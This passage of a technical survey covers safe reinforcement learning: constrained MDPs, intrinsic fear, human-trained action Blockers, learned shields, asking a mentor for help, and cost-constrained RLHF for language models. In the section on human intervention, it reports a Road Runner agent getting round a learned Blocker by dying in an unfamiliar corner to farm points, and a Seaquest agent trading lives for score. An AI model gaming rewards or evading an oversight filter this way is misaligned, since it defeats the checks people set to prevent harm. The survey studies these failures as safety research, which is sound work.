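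Brázdil and colleagues tested RAlph on a robot that collects gold in a maze with traps, where each piece of gold doubles the number of states. The largest maze had 6,553,600 states. Across 1,000 runs with a limit of 0, the robot had an average return of 1,270 and never failed. With a limit of 10%, it averaged 1,311 and failed in 6.2% of runs. With no limit, it averaged only 1,276 and failed in 11% of runs, so the search had clearly not found the optimal policy. They note that a cautious search visits fewer states, which can help it find a good solution sooner. An earlier tree-search method ran out of time on this maze. On a maze with 1,136 states and a limit of 0, it failed in 65% of runs, while RAlph never failed.

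In one small maze, a random shift could push the robot into a trap if it took the direct route to the gold. With a risk limit of 0, RAlph learned, after some tuning, to keep the robot walking in circles until a random shift carried it past the trap.

RAlph has no formal guarantee, because the predictor's estimates can be wrong. The search also stops at a fixed horizon and counts any run that gets that far as safe. Even a perfect record over 1,000 runs is limited evidence, since a policy with a 0.1% chance of failing on each run has a 37% chance of completing all 1,000 without a failure. When guarantees matter most, Brázdil and colleagues recommend an older method that applies linear programming to the whole state space. The largest problem reported in that method's paper had 752 states.

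### Why the best policy may randomise

RAlph chooses action probabilities because randomised policies can achieve a higher expected return than deterministic ones under a risk constraint. A safe action may leave part of the allowed risk unused while a risky one exceeds it, and a random choice between them can use exactly the allowed amount.

The linear program limits how much randomness an optimal policy needs. With n states, it has n+1 constraints: one balance equation for each state and one inequality for the cost limit. Some optimal solution to a linear program has no more positive variables than constraints, so here at most n+1 frequencies are positive. If the agent visits every state, each state has at least one positive frequency, so the policy uses two actions in at most one state. Geibel and Wysotzki cite this result, which Feinberg and Shwartz proved for a fixed starting state when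 reward and cost have the same discount factor.

When the discount factors differ, the best policy may also have to change over time. Feinberg and Shwartz showed that, with two different discount factors below 1, there is an optimal policy that randomises and varies with time only up to a certain step, and is deterministic and stationary afterwards. The policy of 21 risky steps has this form, but the theorem doesn't cover it because the constraint there has a discount factor of 1.

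### No policy best in every state

Suppose a plant can start the day cold or warm. A cold start has an unavoidable 8% risk of explosion, and a warm start has none. Both lead to the same operating state, where the operator can choose normal production or fast production, which earns more but has a 5% risk of explosion. The total risk may not exceed 10% from either start. After a warm start, the operator should choose fast production. After a cold start, fast production would raise the total risk to 12.6%, so the operator can choose it with a probability of at most 43%. The best choice in the operating state depends on how the day began, so no memoryless policy is best from both starts.

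This conflict can't arise in an ordinary MDP, because past rewards don't affect what to do next. Under a limit on risk, the risk already taken reduces how much can be taken later. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) attributes the same failure under resource limits to a state that leaves out the resource information. Adding that information restores a policy that is best from every starting state, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of resources.

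The original definition of an optimal policy therefore has to change. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls a policy optimal if it is best for a given starting distribution, and uniformly optimal if it is best for every starting distribution. An ordinary finite MDP has a uniformly optimal policy, but a constrained one may have only policies that are optimal for a particular start. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) shows this with a two-state example. According to *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (2023), nobody has established a standard optimality equation for the usual constrained problem.

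A car can end up in almost any traffic situation, so a policy that is best only from one starting state isn't much use. In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022) want a deterministic policy that respects the limit in every state. They measure safety by the undiscounted probability of failure. In each state, the agent should take the best-performing safe action or, if no action is safe, the least unsafe one.

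This rule can make a learning algorithm switch back and forth between policies without settling on one. In one example, an agent has a failure state on its left and a cell on its right, with the goal beyond that cell. It moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise in the opposite direction. In the right-hand cell it has no choice of action, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 or returns with probability 0.7. Each step gives a reward of -1 and failure has no penalty, so going left always has the higher value because it ends the run sooner. The limit on the failure probability is 0.85.

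Suppose the current policy is to always go right. Going left once and then always right has a failure probability of 0.82, which is within the limit, so the algorithm switches to going left. But always going left has a failure probability of 0.89, which exceeds the limit, so the algorithm switches back to going right. It then repeats the same test and alternates between the two policies forever. This happens because each test assumes that the agent will return to the old policy after one new action, but the switch replaces the old policy.

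Lee and colleagues stop the cycle by permanently excluding any action that fails a test, so here the algorithm settles on going right. A bad early estimate could exclude a safe action, so in practice they order the tests by time horizon. The algorithm first rules out actions that are too likely to cause failure within one step, a probability that doesn't depend on later choices. It then does the same for two steps, and so on.

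On a larger grid beside a cliff, the simple method wrongly classified its policy as safe for a range of limits around 0.8. The version with memory had no such violations, but its policies were more cautious. *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* (2023), by the same researchers, proves that another procedure is stable and meets some of their requirements, but its policies are even more cautious. The paper then relaxes this procedure with a heuristic that gives less cautious policies and remains stable on the original example.

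### Limits on long-run averages

For tasks without a natural end, some researchers limit the average cost per step. A wireless transmitter, for example, might minimise its average power use while keeping the average delay below a limit. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) presents ACPO as the first practical deep reinforcement learning method for constraints on average cost. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, note that a policy can satisfy a limit on discounted cost and still exceed the corresponding limit on the long-run average.

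In principle, a limit on the probability of catastrophe can be written as a limit on a long-run average. If every step in an absorbing catastrophic state counts as 1 and every other step counts as 0, the expected long-run average equals the probability of catastrophe. Otsubo uses the same identity for the probability of never reaching a goal.

Yu and colleagues' algorithm doesn't cover this case because it requires a weakly communicating MDP, and an MDP with an avoidable absorbing catastrophe isn't weakly communicating. They also have to assume that an optimal stationary policy exists, because under a constraint even a weakly communicating MDP may not have one.

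Under those assumptions, the algorithm's lost reward and accumulated violation both grow roughly as √T, where T is the number of steps. The best earlier efficient methods for this setting had a rate of T^(2/3). At a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. The algorithm adds the running total of violations to the state and penalises further violations more heavily as the total rises, up to a cap. Unlike a changing multiplier, this leaves the reward function fixed on the enlarged state space.

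The accumulated violation is a net figure, so steps under the limit can offset steps over it. This works for power use or delay, where a good hour can make up for a bad one, but not for an explosion, which later safe steps can't undo.

### Constraints on language models

Researchers have also used cost constraints to train language models. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards a model for responses that people are likely to prefer. Safe RLHF, which Dai and others introduced in 2023, trains a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the language model then learns to

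maximise E[r(x,y)] subject to E[c(x,y)] ≤ d

where x is a prompt and y is the response. A multiplier rises and falls during training to enforce the limit. Since each response has a single score, discounting doesn't come into it.

A limit on average cost can still allow harmful responses. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that the original aim was to keep the cost of every possible response at or below 0. Neural networks can't easily satisfy a requirement on every response, so researchers relaxed it to a limit on the expected cost. Costs can be negative, so harmless responses can offset a harmful one. If 99 responses have a cost of −0.1 and one has a cost of 9, the average is −0.009 and the model meets a limit of 0.

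*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several later methods that change the kind of limit or the way of enforcing it. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee, and RAD (2026) constrains the distribution of costs. SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* also introduces its own method, which leaves the trained model unchanged and trades reward against cost during generation.

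Other work gives each of several constraints its own multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that the optimisation loses its convenient mathematical structure when the policy is a neural network, so practical algorithms alternate between approximate updates to the model and to the multipliers. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a method of this type on Pythia-70m, which has only about 70 million parameters, so the test is weak evidence about large models.

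In these methods, prompts are the starting states. A model can meet its limit on the training prompts but exceed it on prompts that people send later, especially if some users are trying to obtain harmful answers. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies how constrained policies perform when the starting distribution changes, but measures the loss of return only for distributions under which the policy still meets its limits. The limit also applies only to harm that the cost model detects, so a dangerous response with a low cost score does not count towards it.

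## Learning to avoid a catastrophe without causing one

A penalty or a limit on risk steers an agent away from an explosion only if the agent knows which actions can cause one. An agent that learns by trial and error in a real plant has to cause an explosion to find out. Some researchers therefore think the more basic problem is how agents learn. In their view, an agent can still blow up the plant while it is learning, even if the designer has chosen the rewards, the discount factor and the constraint correctly.

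### Why trial and error fails

Q-learning converges to the optimal action-values of a finite MDP provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state forever. No single run of the two-action example can meet this condition, because after the first explosion the agent can never act in the ordinary state again. Until that explosion, an estimate of p based on the agent's own experience is 0, so the estimate is wrong for as long as the agent could use it.

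In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to show that a better way of exploring does not, in general, let an agent learn to avoid a catastrophe without causing one. The agent has two actions that it has never tried. One leads to a state with a high reward at every step forever, and the other to a state with a low reward at every step forever. The agent has no evidence about which is which, so it can only guess.

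Theorists measure the damage by regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy. If the rewards are 1 and 0, an agent that guesses wrong loses T−1 over T steps. An agent that guesses by tossing a coin therefore loses an average of almost half a unit per step when T is large. A successful learning algorithm has sublinear regret, meaning that its regret per step goes to 0 as T grows.

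Most proofs of sublinear regret assume that the agent can recover from any error. Some assume that the agent is reset periodically, and others that it can get from any state to any other. Others make the assumption less obviously, by comparing the agent's reward with what the reference policy would have earned in the states the agent reached. By that measure, an agent in Hell incurs no regret from the second step onwards, because every action there gives the same reward.

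### Forgetting the cliff

Restarts let an agent learn from a catastrophe, but it may later forget what it learned. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first version 2016) demonstrates this with a simple game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position s between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of s at each step, so the reward is larger higher up the hill. Each move shifts the player 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise. A cliff lies just beyond the top, and falling off it ends the episode. A good player moves right when below a certain height and left when above it.

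A deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate action-values, soon learns to play well. But with more training it collapses into a policy that always goes right, which takes the player over the cliff within about 75 steps.

The good policy itself leads to the collapse. An agent that stores its estimates in a table has a separate entry for each state, so its entries for the cliff edge don't change while it is elsewhere. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so training on one part of the hill also changes its estimates for the rest. DQNs commonly train on a buffer of recent experience. Once the player stops falling, safe steps replace the old falls in the buffer, and in those steps a higher position always earned more. Training then no longer keeps the network's estimates low near the edge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, where "catastrophic"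 refers to the loss of memory, not the harm that follows.

A large negative reward for falling does not solve the problem, because it affects the network only while the training data include falls. Storing all past experience helps little. If 10 of a million stored steps are falls and the network trains on random batches of 32, only about one batch in 3,000 contains a fall. Rare, very large penalties also make the agent's estimates more variable.

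Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network called the fear model. Whenever the agent falls, the algorithm stores the last few states before the fall in a danger buffer, and it stores states further from a fall in a safe buffer. Each training batch for the fear model takes half its examples from each buffer, so dangerous states never become rare in its training data. The model learns to estimate F(s), the probability that a catastrophe will follow from state s within a few steps. Whenever the agent moves to a state s′, the algorithm subtracts λF(s′) from the Q-learning target, where the number λ sets the size of the penalty.

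In Adventure Seeker, with λ = 40 and a warning distance of five steps, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Pole-balancing needed a warning distance of 20. With a shorter one, some fear models detected danger only in the last five moves, too late for the agent to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues also trained an ordinary DQN more often on stored catastrophes, but this did not help. The scarcity of falls in the data may therefore not fully explain why an ordinary DQN keeps failing, and the early warning seems to matter too.

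Since the fear penalty changes the objective, it could cost the agent some ordinary reward. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an optimal policy π∗ visits danger states with probability at most ε. Let η be the average reward per step, or the discounted return multiplied by 1−γ, and let π̃ be the policy that is optimal once the penalty applies. Then

η(π̃) ≥ η(π∗) − λε

The proof compares the two policies under the penalised objective. The policy π∗ scores at least η(π∗) − λε, and π̃ scores at least as high as π∗ because it is the best policy for that objective. Removing the penalty cannot lower the score of π̃.

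With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. With λ = 40, the bound rises to 0.4 for the same ε, and it is uninformative once ε exceeds 2.5%. This may matter in Adventure Seeker, where the reward is highest beside the cliff and the optimal policy may spend much of its time there. The bound limits only the lost reward, not the number of catastrophes. A second theorem allows for errors in the fear model, and the loss from these errors shrinks as the model gets more data. An appendix adds another term because the agent's policy keeps changing during training, which changes the states the agent visits.

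Lipton and colleagues got mixed results on three Atari video games, where they counted every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agent with a fear model scored more and lost fewer lives. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, an ordinary DQN never scored in the time allowed, but the agent with a fear model learned to cross. In Seaquest, an underwater shooting game, the fear model raised the score, but the agent lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a way to exchange lives for points. This is possible because the fear penalty is finite, so enough reward can outweigh it.

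Intrinsic fear also needs examples of catastrophes. The agent has to cause some before the fear model can learn what precedes them, and the designer has to be able to recognise them after they happen.

### Human intervention during training

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, aimed to prevent every catastrophe, even at the start of training. A person checks each action the agent proposes and, if it would be catastrophic, replaces it with a safe one and penalizes the agent. The person's decisions are used to train a neural network called the Blocker, which takes over after about four and a half hours and checks the agent's actions from then on.

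The researchers tested this on three Atari games and counted one kind of event in each as a catastrophe: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, blocking reduced deaths from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000, but did not eliminate them.

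For comparison, other agents received the penalty but nobody blocked their actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so no reward could make up for causing a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any game. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a blocked agent that had learned Pong still attempted the forbidden move.

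| How the agent picks actions | Still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| At random, using its learned probabilities | Yes | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | Yes | 0.079 |
| At random, using its learned probabilities | No | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | No | 0 |

Random choices cannot be the main cause, because removing them made a learning agent worse. Stopping learning reduced the attempts in both cases, which strongly suggests forgetting. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking the forbidden action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. These results support Lipton and colleagues' explanation, using a different learning algorithm and a penalty that should have been large enough.

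Blocking works only if there is still time to act. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe locally avoidable if changing course just before it happens is enough to prevent it. For example, the paddle in Pong can always move up before it reaches the forbidden zone. Losing a point often can't be prevented at the last moment, because the ball is already out of reach and the decisive error came hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent the loss, the person would have to understand the game well enough to recognise that early error. All the catastrophes in the experiments were locally avoidable, so the good results do not extend to catastrophes that must be prevented earlier.

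The Blocker also has to withstand an agent that benefits from the Blocker's mistakes. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level and score more points. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it. This position was unlike those in the Blocker's training data, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training labels and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the death rate to one twentieth of that level.

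Human time is the other obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the time to judge one observation by the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs and the number of observations per catastrophic example. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 120 × 166, or about 4.4 hours. Supervising a safer agent this way takes more human time. An agent that had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone would try to enter it only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, where dangerous ledges are spread over many rooms, they estimate at least a year.

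### Shields learned from mistakes

A Blocker is a shield, a filter that removes unsafe actions before the agent can choose them. Mohammed Alshiekh and others introduced shielding to reinforcement learning in 2018, using a safety rule that the designer writes in advance. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) studies agents that start without such a rule. Each time an agent takes a catastrophic action, the algorithm records the state and action in a table, and the agent can never take that action in that state again. Other agents can use the table too, so one car's accident could prevent the same accident throughout a fleet.

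The method was tested on a grid where an agent has to reach a goal. The grid is safe in about 94% of episodes, but in the rest some squares contain lava, and stepping on lava gives a reward of −1,000. There are about 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements of lava, and an agent that learns to avoid it in one arrangement learns nothing about another. Only the agent with a learned shield reliably reached the optimal policy. Agents using the same algorithm without a shield mostly learned to stand still, probably because they kept repeating mistakes and receiving the penalty. Agents trained with a method based on CVaR also hardly moved, and so made fewer mistakes than the shielded agent. When ten agents shared one shield, they reached the optimal policy about ten times faster than with separate shields.

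The shield guarantees only that no agent repeats a mistake. If there are 50 different ways to destroy a plant, a group of agents with a shared shield may destroy 50 plants. A shield that generalises from one mistake to similar ones could reduce this number, but Shperberg and colleagues point out that it could also forbid safe actions or allow agents to repeat old mistakes.

Identifying the action to forbid is hard because it may come long before the catastrophe. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2 whatever the agent does, state 2 leads to state 3, and so on until an explosion in state 10. Forbidding the action taken in state 9 would not prevent the explosion, since every other action there also leads to it. The fatal action was the one that led into state 1. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent receives a label identifying the fatal action. A simulator run backwards could supply this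 label, or experts could, much as investigators establish the cause of an air accident. Chance makes the task harder, because an action that causes an explosion once in 200 attempts usually looks harmless.

### Asking a mentor for help

An agent can also ask for help before it acts. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) applies this to robots that get stuck, such as an arm that has pushed an object off a table. Its algorithm learns to detect and avoid states the robot can't leave without help, and calls a person if the robot enters one. A person can put the object back on the table, but an agent that could blow up a plant has to ask before the damage, because nobody can undo the explosion.

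*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses when an agent can learn to avoid catastrophe by asking a mentor for help. In each of T rounds, the agent observes a situation x, described by n numbers, and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what he would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of surviving all T rounds. Because small risks add up over many rounds, the difference between the mentor's chance of surviving all T rounds and the agent's has to go to 0 as T grows, whereas ordinary online learning only requires the average regret per round to go to 0. The fraction of rounds in which the agent asks for help should also go to 0, so that it becomes self-sufficient.

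The agent never observes the probabilities, so it needs a way to apply the mentor's advice from one situation to another. The central assumption, local generalisation, is that an action the mentor chose in a situation x′ similar to x is nearly as safe in x as the action he would choose there. The difference in safety is at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably calls for the same treatment as a 3.1 mm spot.

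This assumption alone is not enough. Let x be a random number between 0 and 1, and divide that interval into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly dangerous, and the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the next. Over a million rounds with L = 1, an agent that asks about 1,000 sections and guesses in the rest will choose the dangerous action about 450,000 times. Each of those choices has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the agent's chance of surviving every round is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor is certain to survive. The general theorem is that, in the worst case, any agent that asks in a vanishing fraction of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

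The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. The exact conditions are a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension and situations drawn from distributions that are not too concentrated. To make mistakes rare, the algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in the family, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and uses the weights to propose an action. To limit how dangerous each mistake can be, it then looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose that action, and the agent asks the mentor if that situation is too different from the current one.

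If n numbers describe each situation, the regret after T rounds shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. With n = 1, a million rounds give a regret of about 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With n = 10, they give a regret of about 0.5 and about 720,000 questions.

An agent that only has to survive could leave the plant closed, so the 2025 paper adds rewards and lets actions change the state permanently. It measures regret by starting the mentor and the agent in the same state and letting them follow separate paths, so an agent in Hell gets no credit for doing its best there. Under similar assumptions, regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states when errors can be permanent.

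The algorithm for avoiding catastrophe also earns reward without any changes. Because the agent observes only the mentor's actions, it behaves the same way whichever states are dangerous, so its guarantee must hold for every pattern of danger that fits the assumptions. The agent can meet that guarantee only by staying close to the mentor's path, where it collects nearly the same reward as the mentor.

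The guarantee is therefore relative to the mentor. If the mentor in the two-action example always takes the risky action, the agent can match him perfectly and still be certain to destroy the plant. Plaut, Zhu and Russell advise against using an agent in high-stakes work unless there is a mentor who is almost always safe. According to the 2025 paper, earlier work by Vanessa Kosoy allows an agent to do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. But that result requires a finite number of states, so the agent can eventually ask about all of them.

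Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Part of it requires a great deal of computation, and when each state is described by ten numbers, the agent would still ask for help on about half the steps in a run of a million. The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how far a new state is from familiar ones, and reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs remains an open problem in machine learning.

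### Abstaining when nobody can help

A mentor may be unavailable or too expensive. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026, first posted in October 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round the agent observes an input x and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an already trained policy. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Abstaining reveals nothing about what committing would have earned.

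The model has three main assumptions. The inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The expected rewards for committing at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. Finally, committing has a positive reward at the origin. The origin represents the most familiar input, so an input's distance from it, ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar that input is.

Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once, whatever the input. Here that can lead to an infinite expected loss. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 − ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the input's distance from the origin, and that ‖x‖ is at least R with probability 1/R, for every R above 1. Inputs at distances between 1 and 10 add about 2.3 to the expected distance. Inputs between 10 and 100 are a tenth as likely but ten times as far away on average, so they add another 2.3, as does each further tenfold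 range. Every possible loss is finite, but the expected loss from committing in the first round is infinite, and later rounds cannot make up for it. Liaw and Plaut prove that the expected loss can be infinite in this way for any distribution of inputs whose expected distance is infinite. Waiting for a fixed number of rounds before exploring does not help, nor does exploring with a fixed probability.

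The cautious algorithm draws a ball around the origin with radius ln T, where T is the number of rounds, and always abstains outside it. It divides the ball into small cubes and commits in each cube until it learns from the results that committing there is harmful. For a million rounds the radius is about 14, so each mistake the agent learns from does at most about 14L of harm on average.

The regret is sublinear for any fixed distribution of inputs. Regret from inputs inside the ball grows roughly as T^((n+1)/(n+2)). Each abstention outside the ball adds at most 1 to the regret, because committing could not have earned more than 1, so these abstentions add at most T times the probability that an input lies outside the ball. In the example with infinite expected loss, that probability is about 7% for a million rounds and goes to 0 only slowly as T grows.

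Caution does not prevent high regret if every input is far from familiar ones. Suppose all inputs lie at distance T from the origin, and committing gives either 1 everywhere or 1 − L‖x‖. The agent can find out which by committing once, but it may lose about LT by doing so. If it never commits, it may lose 1 in each of the T rounds. The worst-case regret therefore grows in proportion to T whatever the agent does.

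Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is permanent in the strict sense. A loss of a million ruins a run of a million rounds but is negligible in a much longer one. The model has no states from which the agent can't return, so it doesn't cover the explosion in the two-action example. It also assumes that abstaining is safe. An agent that schedules maintenance can usually do nothing for a day, but a driverless car on a motorway can't simply stop acting.

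### Knowledge from outside

Heaven or Hell shows why each of these guarantees needs outside knowledge of danger or a safe default action. Research on constrained MDPs makes similar assumptions. Some algorithms start with the exact safety rule, and others start with a policy whose expected cost is known to be below the cost limit. If that policy has an expected cost of 0.02 and the limit is 0.1, the agent can use the remaining 0.08 to explore. This works only if no single step can do unlimited harm, and the main results of this kind also assume that the agent is reset periodically.

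An agent can also learn about danger from safe experience. Saunders and colleagues suggest that an agent with a good model of its environment could predict a catastrophe it has never caused, just as chemists avoid some substances that nobody has ever been exposed to. Plaut and colleagues suggest learning from errors that are bad but not catastrophic, though their present theory does not include this. Somebody who recovers from food poisoning, for example, may be more careful about food afterwards. This kind of learning would depend on the catastrophe resembling milder accidents. An agent could learn from leaks at a plant, but not if the plant runs normally until it explodes.

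## Whether a large enough penalty can replace a constraint

Suppose the designer has outside knowledge of which states are catastrophic and how likely each action is to lead to one. She can subtract a penalty C from the reward whenever the agent enters a catastrophic state, or she can limit the probability of catastrophe, which makes the problem a constrained MDP. If some penalty always produced the same policy as the limit, constrained methods would be unnecessary.

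### The smallest deterrent

Let the catastrophic state in the two-action example have a value of −C instead of 0. Taking the risky action once and the safe action from then on is worth

2 + γ(1−p)/(1−γ) − γpC

Always taking the safe action is worth 1/(1−γ), which is higher when

C > 1/(γp) − 1/(1−γ)

If one risky step does not improve on the safe policy, the safe policy solves the optimality equation, so no other policy does better.

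A risky step gives 1 more reward than a safe one and leads to catastrophe one step later with probability p. A loss of 1/(γp) in the catastrophe would exactly cancel that gain in expectation. The agent would already lose its future reward, worth 1/(1−γ), so the penalty only has to be the difference, 1/(γp) − 1/(1−γ).

| γ | p | Smallest deterring penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 212 |
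| 0.99 | 0.000001 | 1.01 million |

The threshold is higher at γ = 0.9 mainly because future income is worth only 10, instead of 100. The threshold grows roughly as 1/p because halving p halves the expected penalty but leaves the extra reward at 1.

No single penalty deters every risk. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1,000 deters the risky action only if p, the chance of catastrophe each time the action is taken, is above about 1 in 1,090. If p is 1 in 2,000, the optimal policy takes the risk at every step, so the catastrophe is still certain to happen eventually.

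### When the limit is zero

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that a large enough finite penalty can replace a constraint in deterministic systems with bounded rewards, under certain conditions. The agent has to start inside the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which it can avoid failure forever. Once outside the kernel, it has to fail within some fixed number of steps, whatever it does. Under these conditions, above some finite penalty, every optimal policy avoids failure and earns as much as the best policy that never fails.

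The proof compares the agent's value inside and outside the kernel. A safe policy that starts inside never incurs the penalty, so its value does not depend on C. Once outside, the agent can collect only a bounded reward before it incurs the penalty, so its value falls without limit as C grows. A large enough C therefore makes every step out of the kernel worse than staying, and raising C further does no harm in theory.

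The penalty needed to deter an agent from a catastrophe depends heavily on how far off the catastrophe is, because discounting shrinks a late penalty. Suppose the agent can earn 1 per step forever, or pass a point of no return and earn 2 per step until an explosion T steps later. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the penalty for the explosion must be at least about 73 if T is 100 and about 2.3 million if T is 1,000. Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earliest state from which failure is unavoidable. In this example, that is the first state past the point of no return, and a penalty of about 101 there is enough in both cases.

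They concede that designers often cannot compute the smallest sufficient penalty, because the formula uses T and the lowest value inside the viability kernel, and designers rarely know exactly where the kernel ends. The penalty needed also depends on the ordinary rewards. In a simulation of a satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, any positive penalty was enough when the only reward was for holding the right orbit. When the reward was for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, although no reward exceeded 1.

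Massiani and colleagues leave random dynamics for later work, but a similar argument applies to finite MDPs in which the agent can avoid catastrophe with certainty. There are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and each unsafe one has a positive chance of incurring the penalty. For each unsafe policy, some finite C makes it worse than the best safe policy, and the largest of these values is enough for all of them. That value depends mostly on the smallest chance of catastrophe among the unsafe policies, which is why 1/p appears in the two-action example.

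Often the agent can't avoid all risk. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, therefore call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state. They study undiscounted tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state, and prove that a penalty is sufficient if it exceeds

(highest reward − lowest reward) × diameter / controllability

The diameter is the longest expected time to the end of a run among policies that are sure to end it. Controllability measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely, using the smallest difference in that chance between two policies. With rewards between −1 and 1, a diameter of 100 steps and a controllability of 0.01, the penalty must exceed 20,000. The required penalty grows without bound as controllability approaches zero.

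Both quantities are hard to estimate, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent set its own penalty from the gap between the highest and lowest values it has learned. If actions have random effects, the penalty can be too small at first. It grows as the agent enters unsafe states, so the method suits only simulations.

An infinite penalty would avoid the need to calculate how large the penalty must be. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves that, if the state includes the cost accumulated so far, an infinite penalty for exceeding a cost limit keeps every possible run within the limit. *The Weakest Link* (2026) uses the same idea to limit the worst-case cost of a language model's reasoning, letting the penalty grow towards infinity. Both results require at least one policy that is certain to stay within the limit.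 If every policy has some chance of exceeding it, they all score minus infinity and can't be ranked.

### When the limit is above zero

An agent makes a single decision between a safe action, which gives a reward of 1, and a risky action, which gives a reward of 2 but causes a catastrophe with probability 0.01. The designer allows a catastrophe probability of at most 0.005. If the agent takes the risky action with probability q, its expected reward is 1 + q and its catastrophe probability is 0.01q. The best permitted policy has q = 0.5 and an expected reward of 1.5.

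With a penalty C instead of a limit, the agent maximises

1 + q(1 − C/100)

| Objective | Best policy | Average pay | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 0.5% | Risky half the time | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| Penalty below 100 | Always risky | 2 | 1% |
| Penalty of exactly 100 | Any mixture | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1% |
| Penalty above 100 | Always safe | 1 | 0 |

No penalty makes the even mixture the only optimal policy. At a penalty of exactly 100, it ties with every other policy, including the one that breaks the limit. Errors in the risk estimate also matter more when the penalty is near the threshold. With a penalty of 105, the agent takes the safe action if it estimates the risk at 1%. If the true risk is 0.9% and the agent learns this, the threshold rises to about 111, so the agent always takes the risky action and exceeds the limit by a wide margin.

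Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why even the ideal penalty can fail. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so if every deterministic policy is suboptimal under the constraint, solving the penalised MDP can return one of these suboptimal policies. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where if Bob plays each move a third of the time, every strategy gives Alice the same average winnings. But if she plays anything except the same mixture, Bob can change his strategy and beat her. Similarly, the best constrained policy is the one that performs best when the penalty can change in response to it.

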